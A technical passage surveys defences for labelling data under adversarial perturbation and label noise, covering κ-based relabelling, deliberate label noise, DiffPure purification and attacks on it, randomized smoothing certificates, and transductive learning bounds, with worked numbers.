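In the pair-flipping example, a correctly labelled cat has a margin of +0.2 and a cat labelled "dog" has a margin of −0.2. Checking the sign of the margin therefore gives the same result as checking whether κ is 0.

Training that relied on κ was also weaker than it first looked. Wang and colleagues report that the κ-weighted method beat plain adversarial training against a 100-step PGD attack but did much worse against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a different loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found slight signs of gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead the attack but the model is no safer. These results don't directly test the annotator, but they show that κ can be high merely because PGD failed.

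A more recent study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), gives κ some support. Durgule attacked three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and recorded the step at which each of 3,000 correctly classified images first failed. Images failed immediately on the ordinary network and at scattered steps on the network adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.1. Many survived all 20 steps on the network trained with a budget of 0.2. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, and Durgule concludes that the number of steps shows robustness more clearly than the loss.

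The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. Durgule compared the losses at a budget of 0.1 with accuracy under attack at 0.2, where the two networks differed widely (8.4% and 68.2%). At 0.1 their accuracy was similar (73.0% and 75.3%), so one would expect similar losses. The study also compares whole networks, whereas an annotator needs to compare individual images.

### The relabelling rule

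Zhu and colleagues build κ into adversarial training. Their algorithm takes a batch of hand-labelled photographs and does the following:

1. For each photograph x with label y, compute κ and the loss on the unaltered image.
2. If κ is below a threshold K and the loss is above a threshold L, replace y with the label that the network itself predicts for x.
3. Run PGD against whichever label the photograph now has, to make a perturbed version.
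4. Update the network's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed versions, then move on to the next batch.

They set K to 2 and chose a new L for each batch so that only the 20% of photographs with the highest losses could qualify, or about 25 in a batch of 128. The network trained for 120 epochs, and the rule applied only after epoch 40, presumably because the network's predictions are too poor before then.

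The table shows three invented photographs from one batch in which L happens to be 2.0.

| Photograph | Hand label | Network's probabilities | Loss | κ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | dog (wrong) | cat 0.85, dog 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | Label becomes "cat" |
| Cat seen from behind | cat (right) | cat 0.40, dog 0.35 | 0.92 | 1 | Label stays "cat" |
| Deer in a stable | deer (right) | horse 0.80, deer 0.08 | 2.53 | 0 | Label becomes "horse" |

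The first photograph is the intended case. The second shows why the rule has two conditions. A single PGD step changes the label, but the loss is moderate, so the photograph looks hard rather than mislabelled. The rule fails on the third photograph, where the network is wrong and the person was right, because it can't distinguish this case from the first. Unusual photographs are most at risk of this error, and smoothing has already made the network less accurate on them.

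Relabelling before running PGD also affects the attack. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found, in experiments with deliberately wrong labels, that PGD moves an image away from the label it is given. If the first photograph kept the label "dog", PGD would push it deeper into the "cat" region, and the result would be no harder to classify than an unaltered photograph of a cat. With the corrected label, PGD pushes it towards the boundary and produces a useful adversarial example.

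As written, however, the κ condition hardly affects which labels change. If κ is 1 or more, the network's prediction for the unaltered photograph already equals the hand label, so replacing the label with the prediction changes nothing. A label can change only if the prediction differs from it from the start, and then κ is 0, which is below any threshold. Setting K to 2, 5 or 10 should therefore give the same new labels. (Zhu and colleagues start PGD from a random point near the photograph, which could make a difference in a few borderline cases, but small random changes rarely alter a prediction.) The rule amounts to "if the network's prediction differs from the label and the loss is among the highest 20%, use the prediction". A team could check this without running the PGD steps that κ requires.

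So the loss threshold mostly determines which labels are selected, even though Zhu and colleagues' plots show that loss is the weaker sign of a wrong label under pair flipping. With a threshold of 2.0, for example, the rule would leave alone the cat labelled "dog" in the earlier calculation, because its loss was only 0.92, even though its κ was 0. The choice of 20% also exactly matches the share of training labels that were wrong in the experiment. A team with real hand labels would have to estimate that share, for example by having an expert check a random sample.

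### Four annotators on a perturbed pool

Zhu and colleagues compared four annotators on CIFAR-10:

- a standard annotator trained on correct labels
- a PGD-based annotator, meaning one with plain adversarial training, trained on correct labels
- a PGD-based annotator trained with 20% symmetric label noise
- their robust annotator, which adds the relabelling rule, trained with the same noise.

All four used the same large network, a Wide ResNet. The pool came from CIFAR-10's test images. The experimenters perturbed a share r of it, from none to all, with a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031, and measured how many labels each annotator got right.

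Zhu and colleagues published the results only as curves, so the values here are approximate. On a clean pool, the standard annotator was about 95% accurate, and the three adversarially trained annotators were in the 80s. When the whole pool was perturbed, the standard annotator labelled almost nothing correctly, while the other three still labelled just over half correctly. The paper describes the standard annotator's decline as sharp once r exceeds 0.2. But annotation accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on clean and perturbed items, so the decline should be a straight line from r = 0. The robust annotators match the standard one at roughly r = 0.2. At that point, in the pool Zhu and colleagues used, the robust annotator would label about 1,000 more perturbed photographs correctly than the standard annotator, and about 1,000 fewer clean ones.

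The fairest test of the relabelling rule compares the two annotators trained on noisy labels. The robust annotator did slightly better. The enlarged part of the plot, which covers r from 0.6 to 1, spans only 51% to 66% accuracy, and all three adversarially trained annotators fall within that range while losing accuracy as r rises. The difference is therefore a few percentage points at most, and nearly all of the resistance to attack comes from adversarial training. The experiment has no standard annotator trained on noisy labels, which would have shown how much the wrong labels alone reduce accuracy.

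Zhu and colleagues don't say which model the PGD attack used to compute its gradients. If it used the standard annotator, the perturbations would transfer only partly to the others and make them look more robust than they are. The results suggest that the attack targeted each annotator directly. Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of network adversarially on correct labels, and it kept 51.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks on the model itself. The adversarially trained annotators had a similar accuracy of just over half, whereas perturbations computed on another model should have left it considerably higher.

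PGD with 20 steps is still a fairly mild test. On the network that Zhang and colleagues trained, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than a single 100-step attack did, about as much as relabelling could have raised it. An attacker would only need a better search for perturbations, and wouldn't have to account for the relabelling, because it happens during training and the attack is on the finished network. Someone who could choose which hand labels to corrupt might do more harm, for example by mislabelling only unusual photographs, but Zhu and colleagues tested the annotator only with random errors.

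The results also come from one dataset, one noise pattern and one noise rate. Pair flipping, the case in which κ looked most useful, appears in the density plots but not in the test of the annotator. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 labelled images, while the team in the running example has 1,000, of which 200 are mislabelled. The team would have far fewer correct neighbours to offset each error, so it shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

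### κ as a confidence score

A pool item has no given label, but the annotator can predict one and count how many PGD steps it takes to change that prediction. Zhu and colleagues propose this count, κ, as a measure of how far to trust the predicted label. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially with 20% symmetric label noise and had it label 2,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, repeating the test five times with different images. Most images had a κ of 10, and the network labelled these very accurately. It was much less accurate on the small number with a κ from 0 to 6. Very few images had a κ from 7 to 9, so the network's accuracy on them varied widely between runs.

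In describing this experiment, Zhu and colleagues don't mention perturbing the 2,000 images. The network was also smaller than the robust annotator, and it was taken at epoch 35 and trained without the relabelling rule. The experiment therefore shows that κ can pick out doubtful labels in a clean pool, though the network's ordinary probabilities may do this as well. It doesn't show that κ can pick out perturbed items.

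κ, the number of PGD steps needed to change an item's label, may not reliably show which labels to trust. Take the linear annotator from the previous section, which gave a photograph of a cat a score of +4. With steps of 0.007, each PGD step changes the score by about 2.15, so two steps change the label and κ is 2. The attacker's perturbation lowers the score to −5.6, and the annotator now labels the photograph "dog". Changing the label back takes three steps, so κ is 3, and the attacked photograph looks more trustworthy than the original. In a linear model, this happens whenever the attack moves an item across the boundary and leaves it much further from the boundary than it was before.

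A strict threshold might still help. The original photograph lies within ε of the perturbed one. If the annotator labels the original correctly, an ideal search around the perturbed photograph would always find at least one image that changes the wrong label back, so the wrong label would never count as completely safe. In the linear model, κ for such a photograph can't exceed 5. A team that used a robust annotator and left every item with a κ below 10 unlabelled might therefore exclude many perturbed items, along with some clean ones.

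But PGD can miss a change of label that is within reach, as ordinary PGD did for 50 steps on the image that Wang and colleagues describe. An attacker who knows that a team filters by κ could exploit this by computing κ for each candidate perturbation and keeping those that reach 10. Zhu and colleagues didn't try such an adaptive attack. Until someone does, κ is best used to find hard photographs, not to detect attacks.

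### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Zhang and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels during adversarial training to prevent robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, a network's accuracy under attack starts to fall partway through adversarial training, while its accuracy on clean images holds steady or improves.

Their method flips the labels of a random 5% of the training set, trains for one epoch, and then flips a new random 5% of the original labels for the next. If accuracy under attack falls on a clean validation set, the method raises the flipping rate by a tenth, up to 60%. A Wide ResNet trained this way gave the following results on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under attack measured by AutoAttack.

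| Training | Clean images, last epoch | Under attack, best epoch | Under attack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.13% | 51.06% | 45.29% |
| With deliberate label noise | 86.43% | 52.50% | 50.62% |

Most of the benefit is in the last column. A team that trains to the end gains about five points, while a team that can identify the best epoch gains less than one and a half. Identifying that epoch requires correctly labelled images, which a team with noisy hand labels may not have. The method also needs them, since it uses a clean validation set to adjust the flipping rate.

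Random label flips can help where ordinary labelling mistakes hurt because the flips are temporary. A photograph may be labelled "truck" in one epoch and "frog" in a later one, but it has its original label most of the time, so the network has no consistent error to learn. A mistaken hand label stays the same in every epoch. Zhang and colleagues also tested random flips on training sets where between 5% and 50% of the labels were already wrong, and their method still improved on plain adversarial training. They admit they can't fully explain why it works or say what flipping rate would be best.

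Zhu and colleagues' rule also changes labels during training, so some of their annotator's small advantage may come from reduced robust overfitting rather than more accurate labels. Comparing the rule with random relabelling of the same number of photographs would show whether it does.

Other papers also adjust labels to improve adversarial training. *Soften to Defend* (2024) replaces all-or-nothing labels with softer ones that the model helps to refine, and includes tests with 40% label noise. *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (2024) and *rSDNet* (2026) address label errors and perturbed inputs together. Nobody seems to have independently tested Zhu and colleagues' annotator on a perturbed pool yet.

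### Wrong labels and perturbed messages in text

*DINA* (Chuang, Huang and Li, 2025) describes both problems in the chat system of an online game. Its model labels players' messages as spam or harmless. Advertisers try to evade it by altering characters, for instance by splitting the Chinese character for "add" into two simpler characters that look like it side by side. Players can still read the message, but the model may not recognise it. The hand labels are also unreliable because, according to Chuang and colleagues, some labellers feared that the model would replace them and mislabelled messages on purpose.

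DINA handles the labels first and the attacks second:

1. Train several weak models on different parts of the data, so that none of them fits the wrong labels too closely.
2. Combine the weak models' labels, as one would combine the answers of several people, and select training messages that seem trustworthy.
3. Train the main model with DivideMix, a method that treats messages with a high loss as unlabelled and gives them new labels. It trains two networks and lets each one sort the data for the other, so that neither simply confirms its own mistakes.
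4. Train the main model further on adversarially altered messages.

Wrong labels should affect sorting by loss less here than in the pair-flipping example, provided most labels are right, because with only two classes there is only one wrong answer the network can confuse with the right one. But deliberate mislabelling can be concentrated on particular kinds of message, and the wrong labels then form a pattern that a network can learn.

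The training set had 394,681 messages. For the test, two trusted experts labelled 1,000 messages, half of them spam. Chuang and colleagues compared DINA with a BERT language model trained directly on the noisy labels. The random attack replaces words or characters at random, and BERT-Attack picks replacements that fit the context and mislead the model.

| Attack | Ordinary BERT model | DINA |
|---|---|---|
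| None | 83.5% | 90.3% |
| Random replacement | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.8% | 86.2% |

DINA is more accurate in every row, and random replacement barely lowers its accuracy. BERT-Attack lowers DINA's accuracy by 4.1 points and the ordinary model's by 3.7, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 1,000 test messages. DINA's lead under this stronger attack is no larger than on unaltered messages, so it probably comes mainly from better labels. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse on images, where adversarial training produced most of the improvement and relabelling added little. The attacks also differ greatly in strength. PGD reduced the standard image annotator's accuracy from about 95% to almost zero, while BERT-Attack lowered an undefended text model's accuracy by less than four points. DINA's fourth stage also trained on examples based on BERT-Attack, so the test doesn't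 show how it would handle an unfamiliar attack, such as the split characters that advertisers use.

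## Denoising items and certifying their labels

A team can also protect its labels without adversarially training the annotator. It can purify each item by running it through a second model that should remove the perturbation, then label the result with an ordinary annotator. Or it can label many noisy copies of the item and take the majority label, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. Both methods start by adding random noise.

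### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training it sees images with varying amounts of noise and learns to predict what lies underneath, which requires no labels. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a purifier called DiffPure. Time t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise), and for CIFAR-10 they stop at t* = 0.1:

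1. Rescale the colour values to run from −1 to 1 and mix the image x with random Gaussian noise z, where α depends on t*:

   x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

2. Use the diffusion model to remove a little of the noise, add a smaller amount of fresh noise, and move back 0.001 in time. Repeat until t = 0, which takes about 100 steps.
3. Give the result to the ordinary annotator.

With the standard noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at t* = 0.1, so each colour value is scaled to 95% of its size. The noise then typically moves it by about 41 levels out of 255, five times the usual attack budget of eight. Nie and colleagues prove that as the noise grows, the distributions of clean and perturbed images move closer together. But noise also destroys image detail, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.03% at t* = 0.075 to 89.02% at t* = 0.1.

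DiffPure works very well against an attacker who doesn't know about it. When Nie and colleagues computed perturbations against the annotator alone, the annotator's accuracy was zero without DiffPure and 89.58% with it, about the same as on purified clean images. In the running example, purification would therefore raise accuracy on the whole pool from 76% to about 89%. However, it lowers accuracy on clean photographs by six percentage points, so it improves overall accuracy only if the attacker has perturbed more than about 6% of the pool.

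A purifier also isn't tied to one kind of perturbation. An adversarially trained network scored 49.0% against the ℓ∞ attacks it had trained on but only 4.8% against an attack that slightly bends the image, while DiffPure scored 55.0% against the bending attack. However, the diffusion model needs clean training images, because a model trained on the suspect pool might learn to reproduce the perturbations.

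### Attacks that take the purifier into account

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack against an attacker who knows about the purifier. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, trained without extra data, reached 65.24%. Later evaluations found considerably lower accuracy for the purifier.

The attack's gradients are hard to compute. An exact gradient must pass back through all 100 denoising steps, and storing every step takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and is only as accurate as the numerical solver. Earlier work used an approximation called BPDA, which runs the real purifier forwards but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient, often one that leaves the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*,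 this approximation suits simple filters but not diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even clean images.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the 100 steps with a few larger ones to compute gradients directly. They also averaged each gradient over many random noise draws. Their attack reduced accuracy with DiffPure to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under the same kind of attack with adjoint gradients. It reduced accuracy with GDMP, a similar purifier, to 24.06%, compared with 75.59% under BPDA.

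Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that averaging over noise matters a great deal. The table gives results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Source | Accuracy on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the annotator alone | Nie and colleagues | 89.58% |
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
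| 20-step PGD, one noise draw per gradient | Liu and colleagues | 69.04% |
| 20-step PGD, ten noise draws per gradient | Liu and colleagues | 55.96% |
| PGD with direct gradients and averaging | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |

At 46.84%, the team would label about 81% of its pool correctly. The adversarially trained network with 65.24% accuracy under attack scored 87.50% on clean images, which gives 83% for the same pool. So purification is the better choice against an unsuspecting attacker but not against an informed one. (Both figures assume an annotator trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, not on 1,000.)

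Liu and colleagues also tested two purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers that the purifier will draw, and both lost most of their robustness. The researchers conclude that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly because the attacker can't predict the noise, and that they can be weak at removing perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports this with maps of how purifiers respond to small changes, which show that purifiers mostly smooth a perturbation and seldom restore the original image. These findings are partly reassuring for a labelling team, because the attacker has to finish the perturbations before the team draws its noise. The team only has to avoid a fixed random seed that someone could guess.

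An attacker can get around this by planting many near-copies of an item, because each copy is purified with new randomness. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warned in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification underestimates the risk from repeated submissions. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient code and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to a wrong label, and robustness fell below 17.19%. That figure is too pessimistic for an item that appears once in the pool and is purified once, but it is relevant when an attacker wants at least one wrong label among several copies.

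Kassis and colleagues also explain why purifiers fail. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attack with accurate gradients can steer it into producing an image of the wrong class. A majority vote over several purified copies helped somewhat against attacks with a fixed perturbation budget. But a second attack, which changes neighbouring pixels together, reduced robustness to about 0% even with voting. That attack doesn't keep to a limit such as 8/255, so the result isn't comparable with those in the table.

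In 2026, researchers were still proposing purifiers and disagreeing about how to test them. *PurSAMERE* (2026) presents a purifier with no randomness for the attacker to average over, but its test against a fully informed attacker uses BPDA, which approximates gradients. *NADD* (2026) averages gradients over 20 noise draws and uses approximate gradients where exact ones are too demanding to compute. *TARO* (2026) shows that an attack on a purifier that searches for a clean image by optimisation must also account for how the perturbation changes the search. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients with memory that doesn't grow with the number of steps, which removes the usual reason for approximating them.

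Even an attack that uses exact gradients can make a purifier look more robust than it is if the attack stops too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on images of web-shop pages meant for AI agents. Extending the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 points with one purifier and 15 points with another. The sample is small, so the second drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points. Still, a team should be suspicious of any purifier whose designers haven't checked that a longer attack gives the same result.

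### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids this contest by proving that no attack within a certain distance can change the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any annotator f and build a smoothed annotator g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the item:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + z) = c

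Here z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every colour value. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every image whose ℓ₂ distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

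Take a photograph of a cat and σ = 0.25, which is noise of about 64 levels. If f labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" and 1% "dog", then

R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

The proof is based on the most vulnerable annotator consistent with these probabilities, which is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. For that annotator, a perturbation of length d lowers the probability of "cat" from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). If d is 0.3, the probability falls from 99% to 87%, and it reaches 50% when d is 0.58. For any other annotator with the same probabilities, the probability of "cat" stays at least as high, so the guarantee holds for a network of any design. Since the annotator could be the linear one, nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

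In practice, nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues label 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner, then another 100,000 to find a lower limit for pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. They set pB to 1 − pA and decline to certify if the limit for pA isn't above 50%. Even if every copy gets the same label, the limit stays slightly below 1, which caps the radius. With σ = 0.25, the cap is about 0.95 for 100,000 copies and 0.62 for 1,000.

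These distances are smaller than they may look. An attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values by eight levels moves the image an ℓ₂ distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, a radius of 0.58 allows only about 2.7 levels per value.

### Putting a denoiser in front of the annotator

An ordinary annotator does badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, as Carmon and colleagues did for a noise-based variant of robust self-training. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a specially trained denoiser in front of an unmodified annotator. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, found that a ready-made diffusion model is a much better denoiser. They choose the diffusion timestep whose noise level matches the noise in the copies, where (1 − α)/α = σ²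 on the model's own colour scale, and denoise each copy once.

Denoising in a single step leaves the image blurry but mostly faithful. The usual many-step process produces sharper images, but the model often invents details in them, and ordinary classifiers recognised these images less well. A newer many-step method without added randomness raised accuracy on noisy images from 84.9% to 86.1% at σ = 0.25, but it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

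Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that get the right label with a certificate of at least that radius. Carlini and colleagues report these figures for CIFAR-10, with the best σ for each radius:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Custom denoiser (*Denoised Smoothing*) | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
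| Diffusion model, ordinary annotator | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion model, annotator fine-tuned on denoised images | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

The annotator in the last two rows is a large vision transformer also trained on a much bigger image collection. It labelled 97.9% of clean images correctly before smoothing, and 91.2% after fine-tuning and smoothing at σ = 0.25. Certificates of radius 1.0 need more noise, and the smoothed annotator that certified 35.5% of labels at that radius labelled 81.5% of clean images correctly. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger images, the method certified 71.1% of labels at radius 0.5.

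Newer work mostly refines this method. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images the annotator was trained on. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) fine-tunes the annotator on denoised images, leaving out those in which the diffusion model seems to have invented content, and claims the best certified accuracy of any denoised-smoothing method at every ℓ₂ radius tested. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level σ separately for each image, because the best σ is low for small radii and high for large ones.

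*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent figures for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison had 69.8% and 29.2%. But these radii are in ℓ₁ distance, the sum of all the changes, and changing every colour value by eight levels gives a distance of about 96. The certificates are also weaker than those from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because they depend on how closely a linear approximation matches the network near each image.

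### What a certificate means for a perturbed item

Published certificates are centred on clean test images. A labelling team has only the item it received, u′, which may already be perturbed, so its certificate is centred on u′. This certificate still covers the original item, u, if the attacker moved it by at most ε and R is greater than ε, with both measured in the same distance. In that case g gives u and u′ the same label, so the team knows that the attack didn't change the label, even though it never sees u. Some theory on labelling a whole pool jointly also requires labels to stay constant around the observed items.

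The label can still be wrong, because g may mislabel the original too. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always returns the same class. Most of its labels are wrong, yet all of them can be certified at any radius.

Certificates limit how many wrong labels the team can accept. Suppose the attacker can move each photograph by at most 0.25 in ℓ₂ distance, and the team uses the fine-tuned annotator at σ = 0.25 and keeps only labels with R above 0.25. Each label it keeps is then the one the annotator would have given the original photograph. On clean photographs, this annotator fails to give the right label 8.8% of the time, so the team can keep wrong labels for at most about 880 of the 10,000 photographs, however many the attacker perturbs. The certificates' 0.1% failure rate could add about ten more.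 The team can estimate this limit from a clean validation set, even though such a set would not reveal the attack on a standard annotator.

An attacker can still make correct labels impossible to certify. If an attacker moves the cat photograph with a radius of 0.58 by 0.3, the smoothed annotator still labels it "cat", but the radius around the perturbed photograph may be only 0.28, so a team that allows for perturbations of 0.3 would have to reject the correct label. In general, a perturbation of length d can shrink the radius by up to d, so an original needs a radius of 2ε to be sure of passing the team's check after an attack.

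According to the table, at ε = 0.25 the annotator labels at least 79.3% of perturbed photographs correctly, but the team can be sure of confirming only 65.5% of all perturbed photographs. If a fifth of the pool were perturbed, at least 89% of all labels would be right. About 77% of the pool would be both correctly labelled and confirmed as unaffected by the attack, though the team couldn't tell these correct labels from wrong ones that also pass.

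These certificates don't cover the usual budget of 8/255, under which a perturbation can have a length of up to 1.74. The best certified accuracy in the table is down to 35.5% at radius 1.0, and a team that wanted every original to pass its check would need radii of about 3.5. Kassis and colleagues make the same objection to certificates in general, which is that a perturbation can be invisible and still exceed the certified radius. Smoothing may well resist some perturbations beyond that radius too, but the team would have to rely on tests for them.

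### Cost

The table compares the costs for the 10,000-photograph pool. Each smoothed copy takes one run of the denoiser and one of the annotator.

| Method | Model calls per item | Calls for the pool | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotator | 1 | 10,000 | not compared |
| DiffPure | about 101 | 1 million | 29 hours |
| Smoothed label, 100 copies | 200 | 2 million | 20 minutes |
| Certificate, 1,000 copies | 2,000 | 20 million | 3.4 hours |
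| Certificate, 10,000 copies | 20,000 | 200 million | 34 hours |
| Certificate, 100,000 copies | 200,000 | 2 billion | 14 days |

The DiffPure time is based on Nie and colleagues' figure of 10.56 seconds for a single image on an older GPU. Processing images in batches would shorten it. The smoothing times are based on Carlini and colleagues' rate of 825 copies per second on a newer GPU.

Producing a smoothed label without a certificate takes little compute, but the vote among noisy copies is sometimes too close to decide the label. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' annotator abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each, and on 4% when it used 1,000. They note that an attacker can cause many more abstentions by perturbing items until two labels are almost tied.

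A team that expects small perturbations can use far fewer than 100,000 copies. Certifying a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25 only requires showing that pA is above 84%, and 1,000 copies are enough for that if about 88% of them get the same label. The full 100,000 are needed mainly for radii near the ceiling.

*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids the sampling by building networks that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. It describes smoothing as unsuitable for security-critical uses because up to 0.1% of certificates may be false. For a team labelling photographs, ten false certificates would matter far less than the hundreds of ordinary mistakes that a certificate can't detect.

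## Labelling the whole pool jointly and abstaining on doubtful items

The defences described so far label each item separately. But a team has the whole pool before it assigns any labels, and by then the attacker can no longer change it. The team can therefore train its annotator using all 10,000 photographs and then label only those. This is transductive learning, which means learning to label one given set of items, whereas ordinary (inductive) training has to produce a rule that works for any future item.

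The team can also leave a doubtful item unlabelled, which researchers call abstention or rejection. Abstaining usually does less harm than a wrong label, because a person can label the item or the team can drop it.

### A game with one round

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, write the transductive threat model as a game:

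1. The team has a labelled set and may train a first model on it.
2. The attacker sees the clean pool with its correct labels, the labelled set, the first model and the team's training procedure, and perturbs each pool item within the budget.
3. The team receives the perturbed pool without labels and runs its training procedure to produce the final annotator.
4. A referee counts the annotator's mistakes on that pool and nowhere else.

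The attacker doesn't know the random numbers that the team will draw in step 3, such as the network's starting weights.

This game is never harder for the team than the inductive one, because the team can always ignore the pool and use an ordinary annotator. It can also be much easier. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, constructs two-class problems in which every inductive method mislabels at least 49% of items under attack, while a fast transductive method mislabels at most 2%. These figures are one example from the range of pairs the theorem covers. The group designed these problems to show such a gap, so the advantage on photographs may be much smaller or absent.

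Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) explain in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* why labelling the whole pool jointly can have an advantage over using a fixed model. An attacker facing a fixed model can pick the worst perturbation for each item separately. With joint labelling, the attacker has to commit to perturbations of the whole pool before the final model exists, and the team can then use the perturbed items to learn about where the attack is.

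### A predictor that is constant around every pool item

Montasser and colleagues turn this into a learning method with a guarantee. They write γ for the attack radius, which is the same thing as the budget ε. From a fixed class of two-label classifiers, the team picks any predictor h that meets two conditions:

- for every labelled item x with label y, h gives the label y everywhere within γ of x
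- for every observed pool item z, h gives a single label everywhere within γ of z.

The second condition doesn't require the team to know the correct label. Each original lies within γ of its perturbed version, so the predictor h must give both the same label. It therefore makes exactly as many mistakes on the perturbed pool as on the originals. The originals come from the same source as the labelled items, so a predictor that fits all the labelled items probably makes few mistakes on the originals too. The argument also holds if the attacker has perturbed the labelled items, as long as their labels are correct.

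In the simplest example, items lie on a line and each classifier is a threshold. It classifies items at or above the threshold as dogs and items below it as cats. Suppose γ is 1, the cats lie at 3 or below, and the dogs lie at 8 or above. The highest labelled cat is at 2, and the lowest labelled dog is at 9.

An inductive learner that allows for the attack could choose a threshold of 3.2, which is more than 1 away from every labelled item. The attacker then moves the pool's cats from 3 to 4, and the learner labels them as dogs. A transductive learner is given the items at 4, so it has to keep its threshold out of the range from 3 to 5. It also has to avoid the range from 6 to 8, because the attacker has moved the dogs from 8 to 7. That leaves the thresholds between 5 and 6, all of which label the whole pool correctly.

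Now suppose the dogs start at 6 and the labelled dogs at 7. A threshold of 4.5 would withstand any attack of radius 1, since cats can move no higher than 4 and dogs no lower than 5. But when the attacker moves cats to 4 and dogs to 5, no threshold meets both conditions, because 4.5 is within 1 of both groups. An observed item may already have moved by γ, and the learner requires another γ of clear space around it. To be sure a suitable predictor exists, the team therefore needs some predictor in the hypothesis class to separate the two groups at radius 2γ, twice the radius of the attack.

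### The bound, with numbers

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension, d, of the class of classifiers, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of items that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line can give a single item either label, but they can never label the left of two items "dog" and the right one "cat", so their VC dimension is 1.

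Montasser and colleagues assume n labelled items and a pool of the same size. In the realizable case, where some predictor in the class makes no mistakes at radius 2γ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

share of the pool with a wrong label ≤ ( d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ) / n

The theorem as printed doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but the proof shows that it is 2. The class can label the 2n originals in at most about (2n)ᵈ relevant ways. For each of these labellings, the chance that a random split puts no mistakes among the labelled items and mistakes on more than a share e of the pool items is at most 2⁻ᵉⁿ. Setting the product of these two bounds equal to δ and solving for e gives logarithms to base 2.

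For thresholds with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is

(10.97 + 4.32) / 1,000 ≈ 1.5%

Natural logarithms would give 1.1%, which is too optimistic. A team with 1,000 labelled items and a pool of 10,000 could split the pool at random into ten batches and choose a predictor for each. If it allows each batch a 0.5% chance of failure, the bound is 1.9% per batch, so with 95% confidence the whole pool has at most about 186 wrong labels, even if the attacker perturbs every item.

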